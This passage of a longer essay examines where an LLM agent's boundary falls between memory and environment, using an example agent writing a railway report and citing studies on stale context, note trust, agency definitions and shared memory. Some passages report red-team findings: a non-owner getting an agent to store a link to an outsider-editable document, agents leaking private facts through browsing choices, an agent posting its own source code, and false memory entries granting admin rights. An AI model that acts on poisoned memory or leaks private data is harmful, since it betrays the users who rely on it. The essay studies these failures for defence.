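| Search engine | Good organisation | Control and role | Environment, when it searches other people's text |
| Email | Role, for saved copies of the agent's messages | Statistics, and partly control | Sending is an action, but a saved copy can serve as memory |

### One sentence in three documents

The agent writes that two sources disagree about passenger numbers for 1962, using the same sentence in its notes, in the shared document and on the progress page. The three tool calls differ only in the location they write to.

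On the narrow boundary, all three writes are actions, because each changes something outside the model and its context window. If the boundary also includes the notes file, the first write forms a memory and the other two are still actions. The note can only affect what the agent does later, whereas an editor might read the draft and phone the museum, and a stranger might quote the progress page. If the agent changes its mind that evening, it can take the note back completely by deleting it, but deleting the public sentence doesn't undo its effect on people who have already read it.

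Like the notes, the progress page passes the control test because the agent can rewrite every word. But it fails the statistical test because readers can act on it without any further output from the agent. So if other people can read a text, the agent's control over it is weak evidence that the text is memory.

### What would change the verdicts

The most important fact about a document is who else can write to it. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of privacy in systems with several users, compares two arrangements. In the first, each agent condenses what it has seen into a note that only it can read, and this note replaces the original material in its context window. In the second, the agents put their notes in a store that they can all read and write, and the harness adds the store's text to each agent's context window without removing the original material. An agent with the shared store can therefore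 check some of what others wrote against what it saw itself, but its context window fills up faster.

File permissions don't always show who controls the content. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make six agents fail. In one case, someone other than the owner got an agent to keep a link in its memory to a document that outsiders could edit. The document could then change without anyone touching the memory file. The example agent's notes contain a similar link, to the archive page it read on Monday. The address is part of its memory, but the archive's operators control the page.

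A verdict can also depend on whether the agent reads the text back. If the agent lost its notes on Wednesday and used the progress page to find out what it had done, the page would be both a publication and a memory. But reading isn't always enough, because the agent may not act on what it reads. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the correct value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

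If the harness inserted the progress page into the context window every morning, the model wouldn't have to open it, but it could still fail to use it. In the same experiments, one agent had a full transcript in its context and failed to use up to half of the transcript's facts in tasks that involved several facts. Automatic reading therefore makes a document a better candidate for memory, but someone still has to check whether the text affects what the agent does.

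Finally, other people may start to act on a document that was once private. Suppose an editor reads the agent's notes to decide whom to interview. The agent has written "the lower figure is probably a misprint" as a reminder to itself to check, and she cancels an interview because of that note. The file still works as memory, but every line the agent writes there is now also a message to her. A designer who gives her access should tell the agent.

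### The same text learned and looked up

Suppose an archive page says that the last stationmaster at Coldbeck was Harold Finch. One model learned this sentence in training, and another looks it up. Both can name him, but the first is faster. If speed and location were the only differences, it would be hard to justify calling the first model's text memory and the second's a library.

The two models may also differ in how flexibly they can use a fact. Models trained on a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other, a problem called the reversal curse. The first model might not be able to say what job Harold Finch had, while the second could read the answer from the page. In *Latent learning*, McClelland and colleagues (2025) see this as part of a wider weakness: training fails to capture information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful later. They found that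 a system with retrieval could use its past experiences more flexibly on many such problems.

Their retrieval system was an oracle, meaning it supplied the relevant experience without searching for it. A real archive would probably help less, because the agent has to realise it should look up Harold Finch and then find the right page. The reversal curse is also evidence that looked-up text is not merely a slower version of learned text, because looked-up text is more useful in this respect.

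The agent can give its editors the page's address and date, but a model usually can't identify the text from which it learned a fact. Learned text can influence an answer without anyone asking for it, while the page has no effect until the agent opens it. The weights are therefore more like general knowledge, which people often have without remembering where they got it, and the page is more like a reference book. Neither the weights nor the page contain anything about the example agent's own week.

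### When the archive contains the agent's own work

Suppose the example agent wrote a report on rural buses last year and the archive saved a copy, but the agent's notes from that project are gone. On Monday the agent finds the report, which gives one of the two disputed passenger figures for 1962.

The agent's own report is a better candidate for memory than any other archive page. The agent accepted the figure when it wrote the report, and last year's notes could have supplied the same information. But the page carries the editors' names, so the agent may not realise it wrote the text. It might then count the report as a third source and favour its figure two to one, even though the report copied that figure from one of the original two sources.

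Agents can fail to recognise their own words. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that read its earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. A single incident can't show how common this is, but it suggests that an agent's own text needs a reliable mark of authorship before the agent can use it as memory. The harness could keep a list of every page the agent has written and check search results against it.

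Searching an archive can also leave a record, even if the agent can't change its pages. The operators can log each query, so a series of searches about one railway line could reveal the subject of the report before publication.

*AgentTell* (2026) measured this kind of leak in agents that browse websites. In 1,383 sessions, an agent wrote in its memory that it would not share a private fact. In 784 of them (57 per cent), it revealed the fact anyway through the page or option it chose. One agent noted that it would continue without sharing the user's subscription plan, then opened the guide for that plan. The agents correctly recorded the need for privacy but treated opening a page as private. Under the narrow boundary, every lookup is an action, which makes this mistake easier to notice.

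### Calculators, search engines and email

The model uses a calculator, a search engine and email through similar tool calls, but the calculator computes, the search engine retrieves information, and sending an email changes the outside world. The calculator's result adds no information about railways that didn't already follow from the two passenger figures.

Whether a search engine belongs to the agent's memory or its environment depends on what it searches. An agent that uses one to search the archive is consulting its environment. If the harness used the same program to search the notes file, the program would be part of how the agent remembers.

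Email usually affects other people, and the agent can't undo a message once the museum has read it. But the agent could also use email to send itself a reminder that only it would use. These cases suggest judging each use of a tool separately.

In *Position: Agent Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an agent should use a tool. The first version of their paper treated reasoning and tool use as equivalent ways of gaining knowledge. Working out a percentage would then be equivalent to using a calculator, and the boundary between reasoning and tool use would matter little.

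The later version still treats reasoning and acting as alternatives, but says they aren't identical. Internal tools, such as reasoning, rearrange information already in the model's parameters and context. External tools bring in new information or change something in the world. The paper argues that an agent should use an external tool only when it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning alone.

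An agent can't know for certain what it could manage alone, so it has to estimate the probability of success, p, and compare this with a threshold, α:

- If p ≥ α, it continues reasoning.
- If p < α, it uses a tool.

If the confidence threshold α is 0.99 and the model estimates a 95 per cent chance of calculating the fall in passengers correctly, it should use the calculator. A designer can set α lower where mistakes matter less.

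Wang and colleagues also divide the effort that a task needs into internal and external parts:

E = E_int + E_ext

The paper argues that tools can move effort from one part to the other but can't reduce the total below a minimum. This is true by definition, because the paper defines the minimum as the smallest total that any successful policy could achieve. Its more substantial claim is that an agent that keeps delegating tasks it could do itself won't get better at them. That is a reasonable concern while a model is still learning, but the example agent's weights stay fixed all week, so using a calculator can't make its arithmetic worse.

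The distinction between internal and external tools doesn't fit every case. A calculator is outside the model, but it only works on information the model already has. Emailing a finished report to the editors is also hard to describe as resolving uncertainty, since the agent may have to do it even when it already knows everything it needs to.

The notes file is the hardest case for the paper's view. If only the parameters and context are internal, the agent can't say at nine on Wednesday whether its sources disagree without reading the notes, which counts as external tool use. But the paper also lists memory among the things that determine what an agent can do internally. If the notes count as that memory, the agent could answer internally. The rule about when to use tools therefore can't determine where the boundary is, because applying the rule requires already knowing the boundary.

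### Old copies that the agent treats as current

The context window is inside the agent on both boundaries, but much of its text is copied from outside. Suppose the agent reads the shared document at ten, an editor corrects a passenger figure at eleven, and the agent repeats the old figure at noon. The agent correctly remembers what the document contained at ten, but wrongly treats that memory as the document's current content.

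Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define this condition precisely. If oᵢ is what the agent saw when it read a resource R at step i, then:

oᵢ is stale at step j if oᵢ is still in the context and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

The researchers compare the text in the context to a cache, a temporary copy that a computer keeps to save time and that can go out of date. To test this problem, they gave models 40 questions about a set of files. Some files contained an altered fact, and the test restored the original fact as soon as the model had read the altered version. The table shows how many final answers matched the restored files.

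| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files never change | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A file changes and the model gets no warning | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The model gets a warning | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The model has to look at the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| The harness corrects the old text or makes the model reread it | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A warning helped only if the model acted on it. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the warning, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. Correcting the context directly worked better, and it used 46 per cent fewer tokens than making the models look at the changes.

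These tasks were designed to make the old text misleading, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. The prototype also detects only changes made through one editing command. More importantly for the example agent, it doesn't correct summaries or plans that the model has already based on the old text. If compaction had already put the old passenger figure into a summary, correcting the original passage would leave that summary unchanged.

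Some harnesses avoid part of the problem by treating every file as environment. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes an editing tool that blocks an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This would stop the example agent from overwriting the editor's correction. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) distinguishes this direct conflict from a stale dependency, in which the agent has read the changed file but isn't editing it. A check on the edited file alone would miss a stale dependency, so the agent could still add outdated figures to an unchanged draft if an editor had corrected the source spreadsheet after the agent read it.

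### Outdated notes

An agent can make the same mistake with its own notes. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Unsurprisingly, the models followed an outdated note 92 to 100 per cent of the time when it was their only source for a fact.

A second set of tests gave the models a current, authoritative value alongside the outdated note. The smallest model followed a plain outdated note 19 per cent of the time, and the others almost never did. But when the note looked more recent and more plausible, the models followed it 63 to 100 per cent of the time, and the largest did so most often. The largest model's accuracy fell from 100 per cent without the note to zero with it, an extreme example of Du's warning that outdated recall can be worse than no recall.

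Labels also affected how models used an item. Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong item as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The smallest model followed it 31 per cent of the time as a memory, 62 per cent as a document and 22 per cent as an earlier message, while the largest followed it no more than about 3 per cent of the time under any label. So calling a file "memory" can change how a small model uses it, but doesn't necessarily make the model trust it more.

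In another comparison, adding dates and sources raised the largest model's accuracy from 41 to 95 per cent, but the smallest model reached only 79 per cent. Removing the outdated item brought all four models to at least 95 per cent. These models are all much smaller than the leading ones, so the exact figures may not apply to a stronger agent.

Larger models have had trouble with a subtler version of the problem. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases in which a later event invalidates an earlier memory without an explicit correction. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 per cent right overall.

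The wording of the question made a large difference. When the later event concerned the same fact as the memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92 per cent of the time if the question asked whether the old fact still held, but only 30 per cent of the time if the question took the old fact for granted. Newer models may do better, but a question of the second kind would probably be a useful test for the example agent. After the museum has explained the 1962 figures, an editor could ask for a footnote "about the disagreement between the sources". An agent that relied on Tuesday's note might write one.

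### Confusion about who wrote what and who can read it

If an editor gains access to the agent's notes and changes Tuesday's line to "the higher figure is correct", the model may mistake this for its own conclusion when it reads the notes on Thursday. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) compares this to people remembering a claim but not where they heard it, and notes that a claim from outside can reappear as an agent's own experience.

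Harm can occur without anyone intending it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) cites work in which ordinary use contaminated the information that agents share, and other work in which merging memories removed the authority of the original source. The example agent could cause this problem itself by shortening "an editor thinks the higher figure is correct" to "the higher figure is correct".

Omitting words that mark a claim as someone's opinion can greatly change how an agent acts. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested agents whose memory falsely stated that a user had administrator rights. When the statement included "a user thinks", the agents never granted access they should have refused. The paper concludes that agents respond to how confident a sentence sounds, whatever its source. If so, adding an editor's name to the statement might not be enough, because it would sound just as certain.

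*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording each memory's source, time of writing, later changes and conflicts with other information. If the harness checks the notes against its log, it could also flag the editor's line before the model reads it, so the model wouldn't have to judge the line by its wording.

The opposite mistake is to treat a message to others as a private note. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied said it would reply "silently via email only", but it posted the reply in a public channel and revealed there that a secret existed. They report that agents often lost track of who could see which channel. The study was exploratory and gives no failure rate.

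The example agent could make this mistake by writing "the museum's archivist seems unreliable" on its progress page instead of in its notes. The two tool calls look almost the same, and the model would find the sentence again in either place. To prevent this, the harness could list who can read each document beside the document's name, or ask for confirmation before the agent writes anything that strangers can see.

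## What the choice of boundary changes in defining an agent

We have assumed so far that the example agent is an agent, and sorted its stores on that basis. But where we draw the line also affects how well it meets the usual definition of one. Abel and colleagues give four conditions for agency:

1. Boundary: something separates the system from its surroundings.
2. Source of action: the system's actions start with the system, and its surroundings don't simply push it around.
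3. Goal: the system has goals or norms that regulate how it deals with its environment.
4. Adaptation: the system adjusts what it does in response to what it observes, in order to pursue its goals.

They adapt this list from three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde gave in *Defining Agency* (2009), where adaptation was part of the condition about goals. The first condition affects the other three, as the example agent shows on Wednesday:

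| Condition | Narrow boundary | Boundary that includes the notes file |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Encloses the weights and one session's text | Also encloses a file that lasts all week |
| Source of action | Tuesday's note about 1962 prompts the email to the museum from outside | The same note prompts the email from inside |
| Goal | The task and Tuesday's plan both come from outside | The task comes from outside, but the plan is the agent's own |
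| Adaptation | Within a session only | Within a session and from day to day |

The choice of boundary makes the largest difference in the last row. Suppose the agent discovers on Tuesday that one railway company counted some passengers twice, and writes this in its notes. On Wednesday it corrects that company's figures before using them. Under the narrow boundary, the agent has learned nothing, but its environment has improved because it now contains a useful file. If the notes are inside the boundary, the agent itself has learned from one day to the next.

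Whether this counts as learning also depends on how learning is defined. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, and favours treating it as continual adaptation. The example agent finished learning when its training ended on the first view, but on the second it might still be learning on Friday, if its notes are part of the agent. The paper also points out that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, so the field has no agreed definition that could settle where the notes belong.

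### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that all four conditions depend on choices that someone makes before applying them. They call a set of these choices a reference frame and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame.

The first choice is where to draw the boundary. Bohr's stick is one example. Another is a learning program that processes its input through the layers of a neural network. Someone could count every layer as part of the agent, or only the last few.

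The second choice affects whether something counts as the source of its own movement. A bird flapping its wings does, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. To tell such cases apart, Abel and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' causal test, whose results depend on which variables the tester includes.

Attributing a goal to a system requires a further choice, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of appearing to be a rock. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a reward function that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, since no action could have earned more. To exclude such goals, an observer has to add a principle, for example that a goal counts only if it helps explain the behaviour.

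The last choice is what counts as a change. A fixed policy that maps each situation to an action acts differently in different situations, so it is adaptive if any difference in output counts, but not if only a change to the mapping itself counts.

These examples make a good case that each condition depends on a choice, but it doesn't quite follow that agency always does. A person might meet all four conditions in every reasonable frame, and a rock might fail at least one in all of them, so choosing a different reasonable frame wouldn't change their status. The argument is strongest for systems that count as agents in some reasonable frames but not others, and the example agent is probably one of these. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because an open choice can still have better and worse answers.

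They leave open how to choose a frame and haven't yet defined frames mathematically. They suggest that a good principle might favour frames that predict or explain more. Prediction won't help much with the notes file. Whichever boundary we choose, an observer who has read Tuesday's line expects an email to the museum, and one who hasn't would be surprised by it. Explanation may help more, since an editor and an engineer need different amounts of detail about the same email.

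### Boundaries that living systems make

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent has to define itself as an individual, so an observer can't choose its boundary. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The parts of a living cell form a unit without an observer, because the cell's chemical reactions produce the membrane that encloses them, the membrane keeps the reactions going, and the cell repairs both.

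The cell also has norms of its own. It falls apart if it stops working, so some conditions are good or bad for it regardless of what an observer wants. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore count a bacterium that swims towards food as an agent. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors aren't actions because they serve no norm. A kitten isn't acting when its mother warms it, even though the warmth is good for it, because the mother is the source of the warmth. Barandiaran still holds a similar position in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), which traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

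Their main argument against boundaries drawn by observers is that such boundaries lead to a regress. If an agent needs an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, and the observer is also an agent, the observer needs another observer, and so on. But the regress would stop at the first observer that defines itself, such as a human being. The argument therefore shows at most that some agents must produce their own boundaries. Other agents, perhaps including software, could still have boundaries that we draw.

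Self-maintenance doesn't settle every choice of boundary in biology either. Barandiaran and colleagues say that both a cell and a human body maintain their own organisation, but a body contains trillions of cells. Someone who studies a person still has to decide whether to treat the whole body or one of its cells as the agent. But membranes and skin are real edges, so this choice is much narrower than the one we face with files.

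Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, so their definition doesn't exclude software in advance. But the example agent falls far short of the condition. An engineer chose where its notes file is stored and who can open it. If the disk fails, someone else has to replace it, and if the report is bad, the editors suffer but nothing in the agent breaks down. In this respect the agent is more like another of their examples, a gas whose only boundary is the container someone put it in.

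The notes are a partial exception. The agent writes them, corrects them and relies on them to continue its work, so they help sustain the process that produces them. But if this kind of upkeep determined the boundary, the notes would be inside the agent and the weights outside, since the agent can't repair its weights. A program that paid for its own servers, restarted itself after a failure and restored its own damaged files would meet this standard better. It would still need hardware and electricity from outside, but living things also need food from outside.

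### Does anything depend on the line?

Where we draw an agent's boundary is more than a matter of words. Even if the agent does the same things either way, the choice affects the optimal value function, which gives the highest reward an agent could expect from each situation (Jiang, 2019, *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*). For example, when a program learns to play a video game, another program often shrinks the screen image first. The optimal value function depends on whether we count that step as part of the agent or part of its environment.

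On Wednesday, the example agent can either publish a passenger figure at once or ask the museum first. Its sources are equally likely to agree or disagree. Publishing earns 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, while asking earns 0.6 either way because it takes time. The notes record whether the sources agree, but suppose the harness drops that line when it shortens the notes for the model. The wide boundary in this table includes the notes and the harness.

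| | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has to go on | Shortened notes | Full notes |
| Best policy | Always ask | Publish if the sources agree, otherwise ask |
| Average reward of the best policy | 0.6 | (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8 |
| What the agent actually does | Always asks | Always asks |
| What it actually earns | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent behaves the same way and earns the same amount in both columns. Under the narrow boundary, it is already doing as well as it can, so only a change in its environment could improve the result. Under the wide boundary, it earns 0.2 less than it could, because one part of the agent discarded information that another part had kept.

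Jiang proves similar points in general. Moving the boundary can change the optimal policy and its value, but not the average reward from a fixed policy. Many learning algorithms behave exactly the same wherever the boundary is, as long as the form of the function they learn doesn't change. So the objection is right about much of what a running agent does.

Mathematical guarantees depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, with rewards of 1 and 0, and only one possible action. A learner that can't tell the situations apart predicts 0.5 in both. We can also describe this as a single situation with a random reward that averages 0.5. A standard theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least 0.5 under the one-situation description, but only −0.5 under the two-situation description, even though no reward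 is below zero. Jiang resolves this with a different analysis that gives the same guarantee under both descriptions.

For some algorithms, the choice of boundary even changes how the agent behaves. Tree search chooses a move by returning to the current state many times and trying out what might follow. If the program does this by restoring the computer's entire memory, it also restores the random number generator, so the same "random" events happen every time and the search can choose moves that exploit those events in advance. If it instead repeats the earlier observations and actions, chance events can turn out differently each time. Jiang shows that, in the extreme case, demonstrations from the best policy under one boundary can be useless to a learner whose boundary gives it less information.

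The example agent's tester could have this problem too. Suppose the harness lets the agent try three ways of continuing on Wednesday and keeps the best. If it restores the context window before each attempt but not the notes, the agent may read in its second attempt what it wrote in its first. The attempts would then no longer be independent, because the tester wrongly left the notes outside the reset boundary.

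### Whose ability is it?

The choice of boundary also determines whether an ability is attributed to the model or to the larger system. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model may lack an ability on its own but have it as part of a system with a harness. Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Language models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once explicit reasoning and checking steps were added to the system.

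In this case, the harness may only have brought out an ability the model already had, as better instructions might for a child who misunderstands a test question. The example agent's notes, however, contain facts about Tuesday that no instructions could get from a fresh session. The ability to continue Tuesday's work therefore belongs to the model and its notes together. It is harder to say how much of the Hanabi performance is due to the harness.

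Researchers can sometimes find an ability inside a model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small model trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers could work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it was using the board. But an agent could also keep a map of its surroundings in a file, which anyone can open and check. Van Duijn and colleagues would call that map a property of the system. They report that evidence from inside the model is almost entirely missing for models working as agents, so most claims about what agents can do rest on behaviour alone.

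A newspaper that wants a railway report only needs to know what the whole system can do. Someone assessing a model's risks before release needs to know more, because other people may put the model in a better harness. If the assessor tests the model alone and finds that it can't manage a five-day project, the result may be weak evidence of what the model could do with a notes file.

### Two copies and one notes file

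Suppose an engineer starts two copies of the example agent and gives them the same notes file, which either can change. With a narrow boundary, there are two agents, each with its own context window. A wide boundary could enclose both models and the file, making them one agent.

Under the earlier tests, we can treat the file as part of the environment of two agents or as the memory of one larger agent. It is harder to treat it as the private memory of either copy. Neither copy fully controls the file, because the other can rewrite it, but the two together do. The file also connects each copy to the other outside its ordinary inputs and outputs, although it needn't connect the pair to anyone else.

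Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, doubts that there is always a sharp answer to which parts of a program are the agent and which are its environment. He compares this to asking whether the United States and Canada are separate organisms. In his view, we mark off relatively connected and stable parts because doing so helps us describe what is going on, and the larger system they belong to may also matter.

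By that standard, the two copies are more plausibly one agent than two people who share a folder are. The people would still remember most of their work if they lost the folder, whereas the copies start each morning with nothing from earlier days except what is in their stores. As the day goes on, the copies' context windows fill with different text, which strengthens the case for counting them as two agents.

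Whether two copies that share a memory store count as one agent or two matters in practice. If both copies give the higher figure for 1962 as correct, an editor might think she has two opinions when both may be based on the same note. If an administrator allows each agent ten emails a day, the pair can send ten if they count as one agent or twenty if they count as two. Even if they count as two, sharing a store can make their results depend on one another, so a tester who wants independent results should count separate stores as well as separate models.

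### A new model with the old files

Suppose an engineer installs a new model on Wednesday night and keeps every file, and we apply the four conditions again using the wide boundary. On Thursday, the notes and the boundary around them are still there, and the task and plan haven't changed. What the agent learned about the company that counted passengers twice is still available. But a different model now chooses the actions, and it may respond differently to the same notes.

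When an agent's model is replaced, the old agent is gone under the narrow boundary, because almost nothing inside that boundary remains. Under the wide boundary, the agent keeps its records and goal but has a new policy, so the degree to which it survives depends on how differently the new model behaves.

Living things also replace their parts, but they do much of this themselves, whereas the engineer did it for the example agent. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that an artefact has only the identity people give it, which depends on their memories and traditions. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether the example agent survives the change beyond the reasons the people around it have for treating it as the same agent.

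Those reasons support different answers about whether the agent survives the change of model. For unfinished work and promises, it makes sense to say that it does. When the museum's reply arrives on Thursday, the new model should treat it as an answer to its own question, because otherwise nobody will follow it up. For trust, it is safer to assume that a new agent has started. If the editors stopped checking the agent's figures after three days of accurate work, they should resume checking on Thursday, because the accuracy may have depended on the old model.

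### When other agents are learning

An agent's situation can also change when nobody touches its model or files. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) studies one agent among several others that are learning. The rules of the whole system stay fixed, but the world this one agent faces changes as the others learn. Malenfant says this "makes the boundary move".

Suppose another software agent sorts the museum's mail and forwards research questions to the archivist with probability f. The archivist answers 80 per cent of the questions she receives. From the example agent's side, the chance of an answer is:

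P(answer) = 0.8 × f

If f is 0.9, the chance is 72 per cent. If the sorting agent learns to forward fewer questions and f falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 40 per cent, even though the archivist, the email system and the example agent haven't changed. The environment therefore drifts if we draw the boundary around the example agent alone, but it is stable if we draw the boundary around both software agents, because the sorting agent's learning then happens inside it.

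The boundary seems to stay in place while the world outside it changes, because the sorting agent is outside the example agent the whole time. In MemAct's training, by contrast, the model gained real control over its own context window.

Malenfant also works out how long a useful pattern lasts, such as "ask the museum before publishing". Consider the share of successful attempts that include the pattern. If it starts at a distance m above some required level, it stays at or above that level for at least about this many attempts:

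m × p₀ / (d × n)

Here p₀ is the proportion of attempts that succeed at the start, d is the most that the other agent's probabilities can change in one update, and n is the number of steps in an attempt. If the pattern appears in 95 per cent of successes and the required level is 75 per cent, m is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2. With p₀ = 0.5, d = 0.001 and n = 10, the pattern lasts for at least 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 attempts. Since d is proportional to the other agent's learning rate, doubling that rate halves the guaranteed number of attempts.

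This is only a minimum, and the pattern could last much longer if the other agent's changes don't affect it. Malenfant proves that the actual lifetime follows the same inverse relation when the changes consistently work against the pattern. Results from a simple corridor task that can be solved exactly matched this relation almost perfectly, though that mainly confirms the mathematics. In two larger studies, the pattern's decline predicted failure before it happened. The evidence from partners that were actually learning is more limited, since it comes from an exploratory analysis of eight pairings.

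For the example agent, a note such as "the museum answers within a day" may go out of date sooner than a note about passenger numbers in 1962, because the museum's sorting agent may still be learning. A designer could have the example agent date its notes about other agents and recheck them after a few failures.
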